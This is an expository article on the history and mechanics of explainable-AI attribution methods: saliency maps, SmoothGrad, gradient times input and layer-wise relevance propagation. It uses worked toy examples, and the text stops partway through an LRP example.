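# How attribution methods in explainable AI succeeded one another: saliency maps, layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and SHAP

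## What attribution methods are and the order in which they appeared

An attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for its share in the prediction. Researchers call these parts features, and they can be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. Attribution methods belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behavior of such models understandable to people. Interest in them grew after 2012, when a deep neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Bau (2024) writes in *Salience Maps* that networks of this kind are hard to understand because their computation is long and hard to follow, and because a single input, such as a pixel, means little by itself.

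### Models, gradients and attributions

Here, a model is a function $f$ that turns a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ into an output, such as a score for the class "dog" or a predicted risk of disease. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters. During training, an algorithm changes the parameters step by step until the outputs fit a collection of known examples. The result is a trained model, whose parameters stay fixed.

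In a neural network, the parameters are mostly weights. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The nonlinear functions keep the layers from collapsing into one weighted sum, so a feature's role can't be read from a single weight as it could be in such a sum.

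The gradient of $f$ at an input $x$ is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Each one is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network computes all of them. Training uses the same procedure to compute derivatives with respect to the weights, so anyone who can train a network can also get its input gradient with almost no extra effort.

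*Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) defines an attribution as a list $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ reflects the influence of the input feature $x_i$ on the output $f(x)$. For an image, one can draw the list as a heatmap, known as a saliency map. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) calls this kind of explanation post hoc, meaning that it explains an existing model without changing it. The alternative is to build a model that people can understand from the start, such as a short decision tree.

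"Reflects the influence" is a loose phrase, and many inventors of methods have tightened it with a requirement called completeness. They pick a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a black image that stands for the absence of features, and demand that the attributions add up to the difference the features made:

$$a_1 + \dots + a_n = f(x) - f(x').$$

This requirement alone does not determine a single list of attributions. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that one equation with many unknowns has infinitely many solutions, so the inventors of a method need further requirements, or a particular procedure, to arrive at one list. Different procedures lead to different lists. Deng and colleagues ran nine popular methods on one photograph of a bird and got visibly different maps. Nobody has the true attributions to check them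 against, which is why so much later work concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model uses and not just what looks plausible to a person.

### What would change the output, and what produced it

Attribution methods disagree partly because some measure how much the output would change if an input changed, while others measure how much each input contributed to the output. Suppose a linear risk score for loans adds 2 points for each missed payment and 0.1 points for each thousand borrowed. An applicant with no missed payments who wants to borrow 50 thousand scores 5. The gradient, (2, 0.1), ranks missed payments first because one more missed payment would raise the score far more than borrowing another thousand. But the loan amount contributed all 5 points of this applicant's score.

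Explaining what produced an output requires a baseline to compare the input with. The figures just given compare the applicant with a blank form. If the baseline is instead a typical applicant who has missed one payment and borrows 30 thousand, the contributions become −2 for missed payments and +2 for the loan. They correctly sum to zero, because the typical applicant also scores 5. Both sets of contributions are correct for their respective baselines. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, warn that a feature with a large attribution under one baseline can be irrelevant under another.

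Montavon and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity, the size of the gradient, answers the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", while the more basic question is "what makes this image a car?" Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. They argue that a sensitivity map would mark the flowers, because changing those pixels to uncover more of the bird would raise the rooster score. Yet the flowers are not evidence of a rooster, unlike the red comb and wattle.

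Montavon, Samek and Müller helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method they recommend for the "what produced it" question, so they had a stake in the comparison. Koenen and Wright had no such stake and reached the same view of the gradient by simulation. They generated data in which three of four features contributed to the outcome by simple addition, trained a network on 2,000 cases and computed gradients for 1,000 new ones. For each of those three features, the gradient was close to 1 whatever the feature's value. This is the correct slope, but it doesn't show how much the feature added to the outcome in a given case. Sensitivity is still useful to know, for example for a loan applicant who hopes to improve a score.

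### A timeline

Researchers measured sensitivity long before anyone spoke of explainable AI. *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022) traces sensitivity analysis to the 1960s and work on how disturbances of inputs and weights cause self-learning systems to misclassify. By the 1990s engineers used it to decide which inputs to remove from a network. Steppe (1994), in *Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks*, a dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, describes a measure by Dennis Ruck. Ruck's measure steps each feature through its range at every training example, takes the derivatives of all the outputs at each step, and adds up their absolute values. Dimopoulos and colleagues developed a related partial-derivatives method, which ecologists adopted.

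The term "saliency map" dates from the same period. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, trained networks on PET scans, three-dimensional images of brain activity, from eight people per task. They estimated how much a network's error would grow if they removed each point of the scan. The largest values fell in the visual cortex for an eye-movement task and in the sensory-motor cortex for a finger task, as a neurologist would expect. Their map and Ruck's measure both describe a network over all its data, so neither explains why the network gave a particular output for a particular input.

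Two groups developed methods for explaining individual classifications at about the same time. Baehrens and colleagues, in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), took the gradient of the predicted probability at one test point and called it an explanation vector. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (submitted in June 2009 and published in 2010), used the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its players, and treated the feature values as the players. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), then applied the gradient to deep image classifiers and drew it as a saliency map for one image and one class.

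Bach and colleagues published layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. Ribeiro and colleagues followed with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), Selvaraju and colleagues with Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), Shrikumar and colleagues with DeepLIFT (deep learning important features), and Sundararajan and colleagues with integrated gradients. In 2016, Lundberg and Lee posted a forerunner of SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, which extended the work of Štrumbelj and colleagues. They introduced SHAP itself in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Lundberg, Erion and Lee added Tree SHAP in 2018.

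Published histories disagree about some of these dates, mostly because a paper may appear first as a preprint, then at a conference and then in a journal. The dates given for Grad-CAM vary most. Ali Abdalla's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* (The Gradient, 2021) gives 2016, *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) gives 2017, and Bau's chapter gives 2019. Bau also credits LRP to a 2016 paper by Binder, although Bach and colleagues had published the method a year earlier. The dates below are those of the first public version, with later publication noted where it causes confusion.

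| First public | Method | Proposed by | What the numbers are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s (roots in the 1960s) | Sensitivity analysis of neural networks | Ruck; Dimopoulos and colleagues; others | Derivatives of the output, usually summed over a data set |
| December 2009 (journal 2010) | Explanation vectors | Baehrens and colleagues | Gradient of the predicted probability at one input |
| January 2010 | Shapley values for single predictions | Štrumbelj and Kononenko | Average effect of adding a feature, estimated by sampling |
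| December 2013 | Gradient saliency | Simonyan and colleagues | Gradient of a class score, drawn as an image |
| 2015 | LRP | Bach and colleagues | Output score passed back layer by layer |
| 2016 | LIME | Ribeiro and colleagues | Weights of a simple model fitted around one input |
| 2016 (conference 2017) | Grad-CAM | Selvaraju and colleagues | Coarse heatmap from a late layer of an image network |
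| 2016 (conference 2017) | DeepLIFT | Shrikumar and colleagues | Difference from a baseline output, passed back layer by layer |
| 2017 | Integrated gradients | Sundararajan and colleagues | Gradients averaged on a path from baseline to input, times the change in each feature |
| May 2017 | SHAP | Lundberg and Lee | Shapley values, as a common frame for six earlier methods |
| February 2018 | Tree SHAP | Lundberg, Erion and Lee | Shapley values computed quickly for decision-tree models |

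Štrumbelj and Kononenko published Shapley values for single predictions almost four years before Simonyan and colleagues posted their saliency maps, and LRP came out two years before integrated gradients. SHAP, a general framework for Shapley values with a public software package, came late in the sequence. People often present the methods in a different order, from gradients to integrated gradients, then LRP, then Shapley values. That order is reasonable as a progression of ideas. Gradients give the slope at a single point, integrated gradients average slopes along a path, LRP replaces slopes with rules for each layer, and Shapley values average over all the orders in which features could be added.

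The conceptual order of these methods depends on how they are grouped, and papers group them differently. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* places integrated gradients with the gradient methods, and groups LRP, DeepLIFT and SHAP as ways of decomposing a prediction. Koenen and Wright place integrated gradients with DeepLIFT because both divide up the difference between a prediction and a baseline prediction. Deng and colleagues sort methods by formula into seven families and put integrated gradients in the same family as Grad-CAM.

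Older methods also stayed in use after new ones appeared. Abdalla's history covers only image recognition. It runs from the gradient through Grad-CAM to integrated gradients and a 2020 variant, and does not mention LRP or SHAP. Ecologists had a separate literature. In *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (2003), Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven ways of measuring that contribution, including partial derivatives. Chemists still used partial derivatives in 2019, in *Non-Linear Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationships Modelling, Mechanistic Study and In-Silico Design of Flavonoids*, and in 2024, in *Mapping the Flammability Space of Sustainable Refrigerant Mixtures*. Grad-CAM spread in medical imaging, LRP in climate science and SHAP among people who work with tabular data, all within a few years of one another.

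### Evidence of adoption

A publication date shows when a method became available, but it is harder to find out who used it. The easiest evidence to find is specialists' impressions. Bau calls integrated gradients "probably" the most widespread gradient-based method, and Abdalla calls Grad-CAM quite popular, but neither gives a count.

A crude publication count is poor evidence of which methods people use. Wang and colleagues report that a Google Scholar search for "explainable AI" returns more than 200,000 results, which shows that the field is large. But the count doesn't distinguish between methods, and it includes papers that mention the phrase only in passing. Systematic reviews are much better, because the reviewers search by a fixed procedure, read what they find and record which method each team applied. Their results still depend heavily on the field they choose, since a review of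 radiology papers will mostly find methods for images. Reviews also lag behind practice, miss companies that never publish, and may count a team that tried five methods as five adoptions.

Software download counts reflect some of that unpublished use, but they record installations, and automated test systems may install the same package repeatedly. Many packages also bundle several methods. Captum, a library from Facebook Research, implements all the saliency methods that Bau discusses, so we can't tell from its download total which of them people ran. The plain gradient takes a few lines of code in any neural-network library, and its use may not appear in download counts at all.

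Surveys are the only source that can show why people chose a method. Their results depend on who replies, and people interested in explanations are probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about them. Respondents may also later give a respectable reason for a method they chose because a colleague had the code. Reviews, downloads and surveys are prone to different errors, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than a large number from any one.

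### A small example

A function of two inputs is enough to show how the methods differ, and small enough for a reader to work through each of them by hand:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2).$$

If a lamp's brightness is the sum of its two control settings, capped at 1, a network with a single ReLU can compute the brightness exactly, because $\min(1, s) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s)$, where $s$ is the sum of the settings.

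Let the input be (1, 0.5) and the baseline (0, 0), with both controls off. The input settings add up to 1.5, which is above the cap, so the output is 1. At the baseline it is 0. In the loan score, each feature's contribution was independent of the other feature, so one multiplication was enough to compute it. Here, because of the cap, the effect of turning one control depends on the other's setting. Completeness requires only that $a_1 + a_2 = 1$, so it doesn't determine how much of the output to attribute to $x_1$ and how much to $x_2$.

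## Gradient saliency maps

A gradient saliency map shows how sensitive a network's score for one class is to a small change in each pixel of an image. It needs no baseline, and its values don't have to add up to a particular total.

### Computing the map

Simonyan and colleagues reasoned from a linear classifier. If the score of a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, the size of each weight shows how much that pixel matters for the class. Near a particular image $I_0$, a linear function also approximates a deep network's score $S_c$ for class $c$:

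$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The gradient $w$ takes the place of the weights. The rest of the procedure is short:

1. Run the image through the network and choose a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Differentiate that score with respect to every input value by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input. A color image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so each pixel gets three derivatives.
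3. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
4. Keep the largest of the three for each pixel.
5. Draw the results as an image, with brighter pixels for larger numbers.

For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, backpropagation yields 150,528 derivatives, and the fourth step reduces them to 50,176 numbers.

This score is the one before the softmax, the final operation that turns scores into probabilities. A class can become more probable just because the scores of other classes fall, so the gradient of a probability mixes evidence for one class with evidence against the others. Sarpong and Commey (2026) also use the pre-softmax score in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

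Taking absolute values discards the sign of each derivative. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, defend this for photographs because the same kind of object can produce either sign. A ball produces negative derivatives when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is white on a dark background. They consider the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard data set. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, left saliency maps out of their comparison because a map without signs can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

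### Explanation vectors in chemistry

Baehrens and colleagues designed the explanation vectors in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* to work with any classifier, not only neural networks. Some classifiers output a smooth probability, which can be differentiated directly. For those that return only a label, the team differentiated a smooth approximation instead, which estimates the probability of each class at a point from the labels the classifier gave to nearby examples. For a classifier of handwritten 2s and 8s, the approximation disagreed with the original on 2% of the test digits. Explanations obtained this way depend on how good the approximation is, and two classifiers that agree on every label get identical explanations even if they work differently inside.

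Their main application was drug discovery, where chemists need to know whether a compound causes mutations in DNA. The team had laboratory results for 6,512 compounds and described each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures. They trained a classifier on 2,000 compounds and computed gradients for the other 4,512. Chemists already knew ten of the substructures as toxicophores, which tend to make a molecule mutagenic, and five as detoxicophores, which counteract them. When the team ranked all 142 by average gradient, nine of the ten toxicophores came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The exception, aromatic nitrosamine, occurred in very few compounds. The five detoxicophores had a mean rank of 138.

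An average over all compounds could have produced that ranking, so the steroids are a better argument for explaining cases one by one. Epoxides, a group of toxicophores, make most molecules mutagenic but have no such effect in steroids, as toxicologists had reported in 1983. The gradients reproduced this exception. They were just below zero for almost all steroids with an epoxide and positive for almost all other compounds with one. This is unusually good evidence for an attribution method because the explanations could be checked against facts from laboratory chemistry. The gradient also suited the application because it measures sensitivity, and a chemist deciding how to modify a compound wants to know what a change would do.

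### From a map to a bounding box

Simonyan and colleagues also tested their maps by using them to locate the object in a photograph. They had trained their network on 1.2 million ImageNet images with class labels but no object positions. They marked the pixels with the top 5% of saliency values as probable foreground and those in the bottom 30% as probable background. A standard segmentation program then used the colors of both groups to divide the whole image into foreground and background, and the team drew a box around the largest connected piece of foreground.

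In the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, this procedure had an error rate of 46.4%, counting an image as correct if any of five guesses was right. The winner, who had trained on object positions, reached 29.9%. A year earlier, Simonyan and colleagues had scored 50.0% on the same data with an older technique that also used positions. The maps therefore contain information about where objects are, but it is hard to say how much, because the color segmentation also contributed to the result. The team added segmentation because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. The contest also scores maps by whether they land on the object, so it could penalize a map that correctly shows a network relying on the background.

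### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

A month before Simonyan and colleagues posted their paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) described a similar technique for a different purpose, which was to show what pattern in an image had activated a particular unit inside a network. The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, keeps that unit's activation, sets the others in its layer to zero and runs the network's operations in reverse, back to the pixels. To reverse max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighborhood, the deconvnet records where each largest value was and puts the signal back there. The resulting pictures revealed faults in the first two layers of AlexNet, and classification improved after Zeiler and Fergus changed the size and spacing of the first layer's filters.

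Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution is the same calculation as the gradient except at the ReLUs. A ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and slope 0 for negative ones, so ordinary backpropagation passes a signal back through units that were active for the image and blocks it at the others. Deconvolution ignores which units were active and blocks negative signals instead. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two rules and called the result guided backpropagation. The table gives the signal each method passes on in the four possible cases.

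| Input to the ReLU on the way forward | Signal arriving on the way back | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation for a network without max-pooling. Deconvnets rely on the positions of the maxima recorded during pooling, and without them deconvolution failed to produce recognizable images of what the higher layers detect. Guided backpropagation produced clean images with or without pooling.

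Guided backpropagation produced sharper-looking pictures because it removed much of what a plain gradient shows. In a plain gradient, positive and negative signals from many paths mix at every pixel, with the negative ones coming from units that lower the score. Under guided backpropagation, a pixel is nonzero only if it has a path to the output on which every unit is active and every derivative is positive. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that this makes many more pixels exactly zero.

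Both variants lose evidence against a class, and neither computes the network's gradient. Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared, but often failed on images with a uniform background and was the worst at separating two objects in one picture. In *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022), it credited a feature that had no effect on the output. It also did badly in later tests that randomized a network's weights.

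### Why researchers took up gradients early

The success of new image networks created demand for ways to explain them. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus complained that without knowing why such networks worked, researchers could improve them only by trial and error.

The gradient was also quick to compute. A saliency map takes one backward pass however many pixels there are, and it needs neither retraining nor extra labels. The obvious alternative is occlusion, which involves covering one part of the image with a gray square, measuring how far the score drops, and repeating this for every other part. Abdalla's history in The Gradient notes that occlusion takes 100 times as long as one prediction for an image cut into 100 regions. Ancona and colleagues mention a related method that could take hours for a single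 image. Some earlier explanation methods had required retraining the model for every set of features left out.

Every deep-learning library also already included the software. Researchers listed most of these advantages in papers, but they may not be what persuaded anyone. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) gave more direct evidence in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, where they compared their method, DeepLIFT, with the gradient multiplied by the input instead of with LRP. They explained that the product was easy to run on a graphics processor, while they knew of no LRP software that could do so.

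### Saturation

The first of two complaints that led to later methods concerns saturation, which occurs when a feature has already had its full effect, so the output no longer responds to small changes in it. With the lamp's controls at (1, 0.5), the network computes the brightness as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 1.5) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5) = 1$. The ReLU is inactive, so its slope is zero and the gradient is (0, 0). This is correct as a measure of sensitivity, because turning either control slightly leaves the brightness at 1. But the lamp is fully lit, and the saliency map attributes none of the light to the controls.

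Shrikumar and colleagues used the same small network, with both inputs at 1, to argue that the whole family of methods fails. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation do no better than the gradient. The output subtracts the ReLU's value, so the signal passed back to the ReLU is −1, and both methods block negative signals. Occlusion also fails at (1, 1), because switching off either control alone leaves the lamp fully lit. It does slightly better at (1, 0.5). Switching off the first control halves the brightness, but switching off the second still changes nothing.

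Saturation also occurs without a hard cap. Many recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, contain gates whose response flattens at high and low inputs. The gradient there is close to zero even when the input matters a great deal. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) reports that, in a recurrent network with adjustable saturation, multiplying the gradient by the input gave a heatmap of zeros when saturation was almost complete.

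Baehrens and colleagues had noticed the problem in 2009. The predicted probability peaks at the center of a cluster of examples, so its gradient there is zero. They suggested using second derivatives, which show the line along which the probability falls fastest, but not which way to move along it. This works at a rounded peak, but where the function is completely flat, as it is for the lamp above the cap, the second derivatives are also zero. The team conceded that gradients could give no meaningful explanation there.

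### Noise and SmoothGrad

The second complaint was that the maps looked noisy, with bright pixels scattered over seemingly irrelevant parts of the image. Smilkov and colleagues considered whether the network might really depend on those pixels, or whether the gradient might fluctuate so much with small changes to the image that its value at any single image means little. To examine the second possibility, they changed a photograph by an amount too small to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for the pixel they followed changed considerably. Such changes are expected in a ReLU network because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

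Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting gradients:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $M_c$ is the gradient of the score for class $c$. The best maps came from noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. The cost is therefore some 50 backward passes instead of one. The team looked through a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients.

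Researchers judged the maps by eye, but people expect a map to highlight the object, so they may prefer a coherent map even if it is no more faithful to the model. Display choices also affect their impression. A few pixels have such large gradients that the rest of the map can look almost black unless researchers cap the top 1% of values.

Nobody has settled whether the noise comes from the network or the method. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies SmoothGrad while calling the question uncertain, and *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites measurements in which the noise grows with a network's depth. SmoothGrad also introduces error, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining noise to copies whose pixel values fall outside the valid range. Researchers still use SmoothGrad, sometimes with fewer copies. *Attention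 Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, averages over 20.

SmoothGrad's averaging does little to fix saturation. If the noise on each lamp control has a standard deviation of 0.2, only about 4 in 100 noisy copies of (1, 0.5) fall below the cap, where the gradient is (1, 1). SmoothGrad then gives roughly (0.04, 0.04), although the output is 1. It also still measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, not how much each feature contributes. In the simulation by Koenen and Wright, SmoothGrad's values varied less than the plain gradient's but stayed close to 1 for the three additive features.

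### Multiplying the gradient by the input

A simple step toward contribution is to multiply each derivative by the value of its feature, keeping the sign:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

In *Not Just A Black Box* (2016), Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues observed that this product is a straight-line estimate of how the output would change if the feature were set to zero. Its implicit baseline is therefore all zeros. The estimate is exact for a linear score with that baseline, and it gives the 5 points that the loan amount contributed. It is also exact for the lamp below the cap. At (0.3, 0.2) the gradient is (1, 1), so the attributions are 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to the brightness of 0.5. On Koenen and Wright's simulated data, gradient times input recovered the distribution of effects they had built in, but the plain gradient did not.

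In images where black has the value 0, the hidden baseline means that a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. The product looks crisper than the gradient, but Smilkov and colleagues warned that some of the crispness may come from the photograph's own edges, which the multiplication carries into the map.

The straight-line estimate can also be far off. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. The attribution is 0 at $x = 9.9$ but jumps to 10.1 at $x = 10.1$, although the output there is only 0.1. The attribution exceeds the output because the formula ignores the constant −10.

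Gradient times input also fails under saturation, because anything multiplied by a zero gradient is zero. The lamp at (1, 0.5) again gets (0, 0). In a less artificial case from the 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognize DNA sequences that contained both GATA and CAGATG, two short patterns. In the sequence they plotted, gradient times input missed GATA, even though the label depended on both patterns and the network had classified the sequence correctly. An early version of DeepLIFT, their proposed method, found both.

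## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Gradient times input fails under saturation because it still depends on gradients. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed dividing up the network's output score instead. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it, until the score reaches the input.

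### Dividing the score instead of measuring its slope

Bach and colleagues considered a classifier whose output is positive if an image contains the object, negative if it doesn't, and zero if the evidence is evenly balanced. For each pixel $d$ they wanted a number $R_d$, which they called its relevance, such that

$$f(x) \approx \sum_d R_d.$$

A pixel with positive relevance is evidence for the object, and a pixel with negative relevance is evidence against it. The relevances must sum to the network's output, a requirement that LRP papers call conservation. Conservation is completeness with a reference output of zero, so LRP needs no baseline image.

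They argued that the gradient can't meet this requirement because a function's slope at a point has no direct relationship to its value there. The gradient may also point toward a nearby peak or trough where the classifier gives the same answer, whereas the explanation should show how the image differs from one that leaves the classifier undecided.

Conservation alone permits useless explanations, such as spreading the score evenly over all the pixels or assigning all of it to the first one (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015, *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*). Bach and colleagues therefore added the guiding idea that a unit should receive relevance in proportion to what it contributed during the prediction. They defined LRP as a set of constraints that several formulas can satisfy, which is why the method has so many variants.

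### From the output back to the input

Unit $j$ in a ReLU network adds up the contributions $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ of the units below it, where $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is a weight. It then adds a constant $b_j$, called the bias, and outputs $a_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)$, where $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$. LRP uses these stored quantities as follows:

1. Run the input through the network and keep the output of every unit.
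2. Choose a class and set the relevance of its output unit to its score before the softmax.
3. Split the relevance $R_j$ of each unit among the units below it, using a propagation rule.
4. Add up what each lower unit receives from all the units above it. The sum is its relevance $R_i$.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the relevance reaches the input. For a color image, add the relevances of a pixel's three color values.

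If every split conserves relevance, all layers have the same total:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_d R_d.$$

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) compares the conservation of relevance to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, since all the relevance that flows into a unit flows out again.

### The propagation rules

The basic rule, which later papers call LRP-0 or LRP-z, splits relevance in exact proportion to the contributions:

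$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j.$$

The rule has two weaknesses. The bias is part of $z_j$, so it absorbs some of the relevance, which then never reaches the input. And when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the rule divides by a number close to zero. If two units contribute 10 and −9.9 to a unit with no bias and a relevance of 1, the contributions add up to 0.1, so the rule assigns the two units relevances of 100 and −99.

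The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two units receive relevances of 50 and −49.5. These add up to 0.5, so the constant has absorbed the other half of the relevance. A very large $\varepsilon$ absorbs almost all of it.

The alpha-beta rule avoids the cancellation by splitting the positive contributions $z_{ij}^+$ and the negative contributions $z_{ij}^-$ separately:

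$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

The units get 2 and −1 when $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. They get 1 and 0 when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, because this setting ignores negative contributions. Bach and colleagues wrote the formula with a plus sign and the condition $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their (2, −1) is the setting that most papers call (2, 1).

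Samek and colleagues' 2020 review also describes the gamma rule, which favors positive contributions without discarding the negative ones:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)} R_j.$$

Here $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the sum in the denominator includes the bias. With $\gamma = 0$ this is the basic rule. As $\gamma$ grows, it approaches the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

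| Rule | Relevances for contributions of 10 and −9.9 | Layers it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100 and −99 | Layers close to the output |
| Epsilon (ε = 0.1) | 50 and −49.5 | Fully connected layers close to the output; networks for text |
| Gamma (γ = 0.25) | 4.8 and −3.8 | Convolutional layers close to the input |
| Alpha-beta (2, 1) | 2 and −1 | Convolutional layers |
| Alpha-beta (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | Convolutional layers |
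| Flat (equal shares) | 0.5 and 0.5 | The first layer or first few layers |

Early users of LRP applied one rule to the whole network. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) illustrated the problems with this in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, using a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. The basic rule produced a noisy map. The alpha-beta rule produced a clean one, but it marked much the same areas as evidence for the dog and for the cat. By then many researchers had settled on a composite of rules, with the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output, the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers and often the flat rule at the input.

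Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the recipe by measuring how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box drawn around the object. They used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and about 10,000 images from PASCAL VOC, another labeled photo collection. They first confirmed that covering the object lowered the networks' scores more than covering the background did. The composite recipe placed relevance on the object more precisely than uniform rules did and distinguished better between classes. But Bach and colleagues had warned against this kind of test. In their experiments with handwritten digits, the blank space at the top of a 4 was strong evidence that the digit was not a 9, and a test using a box or outline around the object would count such evidence as an error.

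The best rule also depends on the kind of network. Montavon and colleagues noted in 2017 that alpha-beta (2, 1) worked well on the image network CaffeNet, while (1, 0) was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. For networks that classify text, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) recommends the epsilon rule with a small constant. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares rules on artificial graphs with a planted signal, so the correct nodes were known. When the signal had a clear structure, the epsilon and gamma rules put about 93% to 98% of the relevance on the correct nodes and beat the alpha-beta rule, the reverse of the usual advice for convolutional layers. When the signal was very sparse, no rule put more than about 23% of the relevance on the correct nodes.

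### The lamp in two networks

The lamp's brightness, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, is easy to build in more than one way. These two networks give the same output whenever both settings are zero or more:

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2),$$

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

At the settings (1, 0.5), both outputs are 1. In the single-ReLU network, the ReLU outputs 0, so all the brightness comes from the output unit's bias of 1. All the relevance therefore goes to the bias, and the controls get (0, 0) under both the basic rule and the alpha-beta rule with alpha = 1 and beta = 0.

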